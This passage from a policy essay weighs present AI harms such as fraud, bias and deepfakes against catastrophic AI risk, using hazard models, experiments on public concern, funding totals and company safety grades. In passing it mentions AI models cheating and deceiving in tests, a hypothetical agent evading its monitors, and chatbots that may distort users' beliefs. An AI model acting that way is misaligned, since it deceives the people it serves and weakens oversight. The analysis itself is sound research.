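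Other results in the study suggest that the separation is less complete. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connection is fragile, because the 1% of authors with the most connections lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But with randomly shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist in any network of the same shape.

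Co-authorship is also an imperfect measure of shared work, because a safety researcher can use a fairness test without writing a paper with its inventor. Jagadeesh and colleagues, for example, graded some of their model's health answers with criteria written by physicians. The co-authorship study also leaves out journals and company reports, where some of this work appears. Still, it suggests that a ministry looking for shared measures should fund joint projects, because the two communities won't often start them unprompted. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that require a model to resist manipulation and treat groups fairly at the same time. Such a test would show whether fixing one fault makes the other worse, which separate tests can miss.

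The table ranks the evidence that each measure reduces both kinds of harm, so a measure ranked low can still be well proven to reduce one of them.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risk | Evidence of a shared effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards honesty, caution and similar traits | Better health and mental-health advice | Less cheating and deception in tests | Strongest: controlled experiments, mainly by OpenAI |
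| Removing bad answers and loopholes from training | More accurate advice and working code | Removes one source of broad misbehaviour, but may speed up development | Moderate: the spread varies greatly between models |
| Interpretability | Could explain unequal treatment | Early warning of known kinds of misbehaviour | Moderate in the laboratory, none for unknown faults |
| Inoculation prompting | None, since the cheating continues | Can stop cheating from spreading | Not shared, and results conflict |
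| Pre-release testing | Finds toxic or biased answers | Finds dangerous knowledge and evasion | Weak: shared costs, but separate tests |
| Outside audits | Have found bias in facial recognition | Could find evasion if auditors get enough access | Weak: shown for present harms only |
| Incident reporting | Shows which products injure people | Records near misses | Argument only |
| Liability | Strong incentive if victims can sue | Weak incentive, and no direct one for extinction | Argument only |
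| Image filters and fairness audits of hiring tools | Can be large | Little or none | Not shared |
| Emergency shutdown plans | Little or none | Could limit a loss of control | Not shared |

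## When present harms raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe

A fraud hotline doesn't change AI systems, so it isn't a shared measure like training a model to be honest. It could still lower the chance of a catastrophe if fraud raises that chance. For example, people who have lost money to a cloned voice may stop believing recorded warnings from officials and ignore a real one. Martin and Pindyck's model leaves out such links because each hazard in it stays fixed until society pays to reduce it.

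### Hazards that build up

Tsur and Zemel let a hazard depend on something that accumulates over the years, such as pollution. Let P be the accumulated stock, e the yearly emissions if nobody does anything, m the yearly spending on prevention and δ the share of the stock that decays naturally each year. Then

change in P per year = e − m − δP

λ = kP

where k measures how sensitive the hazard is to the stock. Society consumes whatever income it doesn't spend on prevention, and η is 2. Catastrophes do permanent damage and can recur, as in Martin and Pindyck's model.

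In the numerical examples, ρ is 3%, the stock decays by 1% a year, and stopping all emissions from one source takes half of society's income. For a given stock, the severe danger does ten times as much expected damage as the mild one. The table shows the share of income society should spend in the long run.

| Dangers | On each mild danger | On each severe danger |
|---|---|---|
| One mild | 40% | – |
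| Two mild | 40% | – |
| One severe | – | 50% |
| Two severe | – | 49% |
| One mild and one severe | 30% | 50% |

Society doesn't completely remove a mild danger even when it faces no other, because it pays for prevention now and the hazard falls only slowly. When a severe danger is added, spending on the mild one drops from 40% to 30% of income and the mild one's hazard doubles. Adding a mild danger to a severe one doesn't change spending on the severe one.

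If two identical dangers are both milder than the mild danger in the table, adding the second makes society spend more on each, because it now faces twice the hazard. If both are worse than that, society spends less on each, because paying for two leaves so little to live on. Two severe dangers leave only 2% of income for consumption, so the examples indicate the direction of these effects, not realistic budgets.

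AI could also leave behind stolen passwords, public distrust, or other lasting damage that raises the chance of a catastrophe every year until it fades. If the damage fades by 10% a year, its total effect is about ten times its first-year effect. If it fades by 1% a year, the total is about a hundred times the first-year effect. A harm that people soon get over therefore adds less to the risk than an equally severe one that leaves lasting damage.

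In Tsur and Zemel's model, however, each stock raises only its own hazard. A link from present harms to extinction needs another term.

### A break-even of 1 in 12,000

The simplest version is

λ = λ₀ + γh

Here λ is the yearly hazard of extinction, h is the year's present harm as a share of consumption, λ₀ is the hazard without that harm, and γ is how strongly h affects λ. If the damage lasts, γ should include its effect in later years.

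Suppose that removing a present harm for one year is directly worth 1% of that year's consumption. On Jones's baseline, remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so lowering the chance of extinction by p is worth about 120p years of consumption. The two benefits are equal when p = 0.01/120, or about 1 in 12,000. If removing a harm is directly worth h years of consumption and also lowers the chance of extinction by γh, its total value is h × (1 + 120γ).

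| Rise in the chance of extinction from a harm worth 1% of consumption | γ | Indirect benefit per dollar of direct benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 120,000 | 0.0008 | $0.10 |
| 1 in 12,000 | 0.008 | $1 |
| 1 in 1,200 | 0.08 | $10 |

For AI fraud in the United States, at the middle estimate of 0.03% of consumption, the break-even is only 1 in 400,000, so even a weak link to catastrophic risk can be worth more than the direct benefit. But nobody has measured γ, and people living through the scenarios in the three rows could not tell them apart.

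γ is limited because present harms can't cause more extinction risk than exists. If the hazard is 1% a year, as Hubinger's estimate implies, a harm worth 1% of consumption breaks even by causing less than a hundredth of that hazard. If the hazard is 1 in 10,000 a year, the harm would have to cause five-sixths of it, assuming that the damage fades within the year. At 1 in 100,000, the harm couldn't break even at all. So people who think extinction from AI is extremely unlikely can't make the effect on extinction risk their main reason for fighting present harms.

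Less is at stake in a catastrophe that people survive. If it destroyed a tenth of the value of everyone's remaining life, the break-even would be 1 in 1,200.

A single γ for all present harms is also too crude. A stolen pension and a break-in at a power company might cost the same amount, but the break-in seems much more likely to lead to something worse. The ministry would need a separate γ for each kind of harm, and a reason to think each one isn't zero.

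### Risk factors and shared knowledge

Toby Ord calls something a risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being such a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe how the AI of that time could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and uncontrolled AI. For example, rivalry between states could lead developers to neglect safety, and surveillance could help a repressive government make itself permanent. They give no probabilities and mostly leave aside how AI could reduce the same dangers, so it is unclear whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall.

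Several of these paths to catastrophe don't begin with a present harm. An arms race can put everyone in danger before it causes any injuries, and a fraud hotline, which addresses a present harm, wouldn't slow it down.

Misinformation is a present harm that can make a catastrophe more likely by eroding shared knowledge. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that quarantines and vaccination work only if the public cooperates, and that false claims spread widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Convincing fakes also let people dismiss true evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. If a company published genuine records of an AI agent evading its monitors, officials who didn't want to act could call the records fabricated. AlgorithmWatch similarly argues that rights violations weaken democracy, and that weak democracies coordinate badly.

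On this path, present harms affect how well people respond to a danger, so they multiply the hazard rather than add to it. Suppose a deadly engineered virus has a 1% chance of escaping each year, and the response has a 10% chance of failing, which would cause extinction. The hazard is then 0.1% a year. If distrust raises the chance of failure to 11%, the annual hazard rises by 1 in 10,000. If the virus had only a 0.1% chance of escaping, the same distrust would add 1 in 100,000. Work on trust and work on preventing escapes are therefore substitutes, since progress on one reduces the value of the other, as with safer laboratories and early detection in Shulman and Thornley's example.

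This is the most plausible of the paths that start from present harms, because people have seen each of its early steps. But nobody has traced such a path all the way to a catastrophe. The ministry might do better to tackle the danger directly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's figure of $1.4 million for the annual budget of the UN's Biological Weapons Convention. A few million dollars for work of that kind could easily reduce the danger from engineered diseases more than the same money spent on removing deepfakes.

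### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments are too distrusted and distracted to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

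The first steps have precedents, since failures do spread through power grids and automated trading. Kasirzadeh also cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that disrupted the whole world. That is good evidence that crises spread, but because societies recovered, it is poor evidence that they become irreversible. She accepts that researchers still have to model these feedbacks and test the models against history, and she doesn't estimate the threshold for collapse.

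If there is a threshold, a constant γ is wrong. Reducing harm doesn't affect the chance of collapse while society is safely below the threshold, but it can prevent a collapse when society is about to cross it. If the threshold's location is unknown, the estimated risk rises more smoothly with damage. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units of accumulated damage. The first unit then has a 1% chance of causing a collapse. If society has reached 50 units without collapsing, the next unit has a 2% chance. Under this assumption, γ rises as damage builds up, and the case for repairing old damage gets stronger.

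Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedbacks that make things worse. People who dislike how AI affects them also organise and resist, which can slow or reverse a trend. The criticism is mostly fair. Kasirzadeh considers resistance to surveillance only as a cause of more surveillance, although her general model allows for temporary recoveries. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would make AI safe, and he expects conflict over AI to be a major source of disruption in its own right.

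### Losing influence without a disaster

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to catastrophe that doesn't require a collapse. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and people may gradually lose influence over what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can more easily ignore their citizens.

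*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler version: AI becomes capable, companies adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. It therefore recommends managing the later steps, including by making sure people's needs are met. A government could break that chain by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a serious objection to relying on payments alone, though voters who still had real power could use it to protect both the payments and their influence.

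Most present harms have little to do with this path, because it depends on products that people want. A ministry that made fraud rarer and chatbots safer might speed it up by giving people more reason to trust AI, in which case γ would be negative for those harms. Job losses are more closely related, but the ministry would have to ask whether a programme preserved people's influence or only their income.

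The figure of 120 years of consumption also overstates what people would lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. They might still be numerous and prosperous. If, for illustration, people valued such a life at half of a normal one, the loss would be 60 years of consumption, and the break-even for a harm worth 1% of consumption would be 1 in 6,000.

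Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a related loss of control in individuals. They used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated these cases more positively than the average conversation.

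Sharma and colleagues don't know what caused the rise, and a change in who sends feedback could explain it. They suggest that people who work with AI might outcompete people who don't, even if the AI distorts its users' judgement, so that a growing share of important work no longer reflects human values. They can't test this with their conversation data, which doesn't measure who gains influence in the economy.

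Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Changes in these would be good evidence that people were losing influence to AI. They wouldn't settle whether the loss was permanent, and it would be a catastrophe only if it was.

### Failures that serve as warnings

Present harms can also lower the chance of a catastrophe by frightening people into acting. Within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a convention to warn each other of nuclear accidents. Banks also learn from much smaller failures. The international banking rules known as Basel II treat near misses as information for managing risk, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). EU rules for financial firms group computer failures that share a root cause, so several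 incidents that seem minor on their own can together count as a major one.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which forecasters who disagreed about AI risk tried to settle their differences. During the project, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to the risk since the release of GPT-4. But that attention was a response to an impressive product rather than to a harm, and three people's opinions are very weak evidence that attention makes anyone safer.

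Safeguards may also address only the failure that prompted them, as X's restriction on Grok's image tool did. And a display of dangerous power can make people want more of it. Jedlička notes that the Manhattan Project's success in building the first atomic bombs contributed to heavy spending on science with military uses.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster wouldn't by itself slow a race between AI developers. Suppose, for illustration, that the first company to deploy a powerful system wins a prize of 100, unless the system causes a disaster that hurts both companies equally. The chance of disaster is 10% whichever company goes first. A warning then convinces both companies that each would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead of 500.

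| What happens | Value to a company before the warning | Value after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | 40 | −10 |
| Its rival deploys first | −50 | −100 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

A company does better by 90 if it goes first than if its rival does, both before and after the warning. If each company believes its own system has a 10% chance of disaster and its rival's has a 12% chance, the advantage of going first rises from 100 to 110, so the warning makes the race worse.

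But the last row shows that the warning also gives each company a reason to accept a ban, if someone can enforce it. Before the warning, each company would rather win the race than have both stop, but afterward each would rather have both stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to lead to liability rules that change what the companies stand to gain. A warning is therefore most useful when a government is ready to act on it.

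None of this is a good reason to leave present harms alone, because people could get the same warnings more cheaply, and many present harms, such as hidden discrimination, give no warning anyway. Suppose a failure costs 0.1% of consumption and prompts safeguards that lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 50,000 (again illustrative). The safeguards are worth 0.24% of consumption, so preventing the failure would make society worse off only if no cheaper warning would prompt the same safeguards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how researchers could stage controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warnings, and it lists as an open question which past warnings led to effective change.

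### A link that any cause can claim

A schools ministry could argue that it lowers the risk of catastrophe because educated voters choose better AI policy, and a transport ministry could argue the same because good roads help in an emergency. If each life is valued at 120 years of consumption, a $10 million programme in the United States would justify its cost by lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 250 million, an effect too small for any study to detect. Nobody could rule out that reducing a present harm raises the risk. Less fraud, for example, might leave people less suspicious of persuasive machines, and so easier for a dangerous AI to manipulate.

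I think this objection defeats any claim that is supported only by a plausible story, but it is weaker against a claim whose steps someone can measure.

Climate scientists face a similar problem with tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, because one collapse can make another more or less likely. They ask experts to estimate how much. *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements* (Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss, 2025) cites a judgement that the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet would multiply the chance of Greenland's ice sheet starting to collapse by between 1 and 2, where 1 means no effect. The paper's model also includes links that make a collapse less likely, and it draws on a review that rated the evidence for each link and how much researchers agreed about it.

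Such links can change policy greatly. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016) found that tipping points nearly double the best carbon tax today. *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* raises the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide from $15 to $116, though part of the increase comes from more realistic assumptions about how policymakers view risk.

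The ministry could ask AI experts for the same kind of factor. Suppose, for illustration, they judge that a harm worth 1% of consumption multiplies the hazard of extinction by between 1 and 1.2, and that the hazard is otherwise 0.1% a year. The indirect benefit of removing the harm is then between zero and 2.4 times the direct benefit. Such a wide range fairly reflects the experts' uncertainty, but they have no theory comparable to the physics of ice and oceans, which climate experts can use to check their estimates.

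Forecasters can at least make their estimates consistent. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find events that would change their estimates of extinction risk. A person's estimates with and without an event, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to their starting estimate. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone who starts at 25% and would drop to 6.2% after an event with a 20% chance of happening must rise to 29.7% if it doesn't happen. Anyone who says that less fraud would make them much more optimistic must also say how much more pessimistic they would be if fraud didn't fall.

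The question also has to be about causes, so the ministry should ask how the risk would change if a new policy halved fraud while AI stayed equally capable. If it asks how the risk would change if fraud doubled by 2030, experts may raise their estimates because more fraud is a sign of more capable AI, even if the fraud itself does nothing to cause a catastrophe.

Experiments could test some of the steps. Researchers could show deepfake scams to a random half of a group of volunteers, then check a month later whether that half was less likely than the other to believe a genuine emergency alert. If there was no difference, the ministry would have little reason to count that path. If there was a difference, records of floods and epidemics could help show how many more people die when the public ignores official warnings. The ministry would then have to guess only about the last step, from those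 deaths to extinction.

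## How attention, money and law are divided now, and whether one cause crowds out the other

Critics who say that warnings of extinction distract from present harms are making a causal claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this claim into three questions about each supposed effect: whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it drew anyone away from present harms. One supposed effect is that the warnings bring hype and investment to AI companies. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought the investment, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did attract investors, that wouldn't show that anybody stopped working on fraud or discrimination.

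### A test on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public with three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

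Participants then rated whether AI could cause existential and immediate harms, how likely these harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column uses their corrected figures.

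| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
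| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just misses (P = 0.051) |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven effects on immediate harm is negative, the direction we would expect if the headlines distracted people. That effect is less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and expected the two to have roughly equal impacts if they occurred.

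This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. But the ratings didn't force a trade-off, since a participant could give every risk a ten. The experiments also measured opinions straight after one short reading, so years of coverage could still have a different effect. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes rightly claims only that talking about long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

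### Editors and legislators

Editors have limited front-page space and committees have limited sitting days, so they have to choose between subjects in a way that Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the study's result counts against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

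The events of 2023 are a natural test of whether concern about catastrophic risk crowds out concern about present harms. That spring, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. If legislators had a fixed amount of attention, present harms should have dropped off their agenda soon afterwards.

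In the United States, warnings about catastrophic risk didn't stop policymakers from addressing present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislators' attention, yet she called the order comprehensive. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 set back both causes.

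The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is the better example for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risks were about catastrophic ones, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That division is sensible if those bodies do the work, but a summit attracts attention from ministers and newspapers, and present harms got little of it that week.

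Google searches show little sign that concern about extinction distracted people from present harms. In the months after extinction became a news story, searches for AI ethics were about one standard deviation (a measure of usual variation) higher than in the months before, and searches for algorithmic bias were half a standard deviation higher. Interest in AI overall was also rising, which could hide some distraction. In a simple model that allows for this, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 and lowered searches for copyright by 0.3. Most of the other effects were close to zero. The model leaves out everything else that might have driven both kinds of search, such as a lawsuit or a new product, so I put much less weight on it than on the experiments.

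### Jobs and children move people more than extinction

Campaigners who fear a catastrophe have begun to ask whether talking about present harms would win them more support than talking about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so respondents had to choose between messages rather than rate each one.

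Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. It may have done badly partly because extinction is abstract, rather than because the disaster is so large. Weapons that could kill millions are also a catastrophic risk, and people found messages about them more compelling.

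Trippenbach and colleagues also point to searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. His death prompted people to look up regulation, which two years of warnings about human extinction had not done.

The test measured which message people preferred, not whether they acted on it. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the issue with politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The finding suits the plans of the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk and employs two of the four researchers.

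Trippenbach and colleagues then argue that anger about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. They didn't test this claim, and it could easily be wrong. A legislature might respond to worried parents by restricting companion chatbots for under-18s and then consider AI dealt with. Attention to the present harm would then have used up the demand for a law on loss of control.

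### How much money each side has

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders of AI safety, which together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Some of the funders' figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passed it to another, though Manifund thinks this makes little difference to the total. The expected total for 2026 is almost twenty times Shulman and Thornley's figure of under $100 million a year for catastrophic risk from AI, which is therefore out of date.

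Over half of the 2026 total comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. These sums cover technical research, security, and training and recruiting people for the field. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher, at $409 million, because it also includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

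The second-largest entry, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is among the least certain. The foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. Not all of this money is for catastrophic risk. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas: engineered pandemics, cyber defence, control of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. OpenAI put one of its co-founders, Wojciech Zaremba, in charge of the programme.

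On the other side, the largest pledge is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme, which averages $100 million a year. Much of the money will go to things other than reducing harm, since the programme's five priorities include education and the arts. The first grants from its shared fund were much smaller. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, among others, and $10 million for applicants still to be chosen.

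Governments also fund some of the work. According to the British science ministry, DSIT, the UK's AI Security Institute had £66 million in 2025/26 and will have £60 million a year until 2029/30. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed about four times the institute's annual budget.

| Source | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen AI safety funders | $570 million in 2025, $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Mostly catastrophic risk, with some work on young people and some double counting |
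| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Rights, work, democracy and security, but also education and the arts |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | The institute's whole budget |

By these figures, donors give about eighteen times as much to AI safety as Humanity AI's foundations plan to spend each year. That doesn't mean society as a whole spends more on catastrophic risk. Bank fraud departments, police who investigate abuse imagery, and social media moderation teams all now deal with harm that involves AI, but nobody adds up the AI part of their budgets. The FBI team that freezes stolen transfers, for example, works against present harms from AI but doesn't appear in any list of AI funding.

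A ministry deciding where its $100 million will do the most good should therefore look at individual problems. A charity that audits hiring tools has few donors to turn to, whereas banks already have a strong interest in stopping fraud.

### Whether the new money came from the other side

Coefficient Giving's money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They weren't major funders of AI ethics, so if AI safety took money from other causes, it most likely came from the foundation's older ones, global health and farm animal welfare. But Coefficient Giving reports that it is significantly increasing its giving to both.

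GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) supports this for global health. GiveWell, which recommends health charities in poor countries, announced in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving had raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion. Earlier that year, GiveWell had lowered the cost-effectiveness it requires of a programme from eight times its benchmark to six. If it had been losing donors to AI safety, it would have had to raise that requirement. Moskovitz and Tuna might still have given even more to health if they had never worried about AI, and no published figure can rule that out.

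Some AI safety spending also funds global health. Coefficient Giving invests in certain for-profit companies that work on AI and biosecurity. By default, it donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. According to Manifund, the foundation reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

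Funders of AI ethics didn't withdraw after 2023 either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Foundations may have planned these grants before the risk of extinction was in the news, but Humanity AI came more than two years later and is far larger.

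The two groups of funders partly overlap. The Packard Foundation is one of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI, and its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 in grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce the risks.

All this supports Krakovna's view in 2018 that resources for both causes were growing, rather than being divided from a fixed total, but one cause's resources have grown much faster than the other's. The gap may widen as AI companies go public. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away nearly $40 billion, though Coefficient Giving's chief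 executive, Alexander Berger, notes that this is less than 10% of all American philanthropy. Many of the donors would be AI company employees, who may well be more interested in controlling powerful models than in auditing credit scores. The money also depends on the success of the companies whose products cause the danger.

### Competing for people

Money from outside can still cause crowding out, because the organisations that receive it have to find staff. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 400 full-time staff worked on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them in technical research, and 1,100 in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. A commenter pointed out that the count missed dozens of organisations, so the true number is probably higher, but it can't have grown as fast as the money, which is set to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. Coefficient Giving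 says its main constraint is staff time, and it encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries.

Government institutes already seem to be losing staff to organisations funded by charities. The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, named Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist. He now leads Resolution, a new research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Berger told Smith that government institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. He should be well placed to know, since his foundation funds their competitors, but he made the point to argue that charities should do more.

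There is less evidence that AI safety hires people away from AI ethics. Krakovna saw few researchers moving between the two, and the groups still rarely write papers together. Nobody has a comparable headcount for ethics. Counting papers can't replace one, because nearly a tenth of those in Roytburg and Miller's study used the vocabulary of both fields, and a paper on interpretability could belong to either. Surveying recent hires at safety organisations about their previous jobs would answer the question much better.

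### How AI companies score on each

AI companies employ many of the people who could reduce either kind of harm, but they rarely publish safety budgets that separate the two. The best comparison of their work is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to grade them from A to F.

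| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| Meta | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Every company in the table has at least as good a grade for current harms as for existential safety. None has a good grade for existential safety and a bad one for current harms, as some should if work on preventing extinction led companies to neglect present harms. The three companies with the best grades for existential safety also have good grades for current harms compared with the rest of the table. With letter grades converted to numbers, the correlation between the two is about 0.75. Nine companies are too few to prove much, and a well-organised company that publishes a lot will get better grades on both.

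The grades are also a poor guide to how companies divide their effort. The grade for current harms depends mostly on standard tests of a model's behaviour, which the institute admits understate real harm. One reviewer called the result "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". A company can pass the tests while families sue it over a suicide, although the 2026 edition adds indicators for serious incidents and military use. The existential safety grade depends more on whether a company has a credible plan for controlling systems more capable than today's. A company could spend far more on that problem than on preventing abuse imagery and still get a D, because nobody has solved it.

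Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that grades were also low in the previous edition, which covered eight companies, with few above a C. The reviewers say Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. This is consistent with the critics' suspicion that companies talk about extinction more than they act on it. But the reviewers found the companies' work on extinction even weaker than their work on present harms, which doesn't fit the idea that this talk has pulled staff away from present harms.

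### The EU amends its AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for the two kinds of danger. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover tools that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so they mainly concern present harms such as discrimination. Its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" apply to the most capable models and require developers to assess and reduce large-scale dangers and to report serious incidents.

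An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make naked pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban started applying on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

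The new dates apply to high-risk systems, not to models with systemic risk. Developers of those models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Just before the amendment took effect, the Future of Life Institute listed enforcement of these duties among the "real levers" for holding companies to account, and warned that they would matter only if regulators enforced them rigorously.

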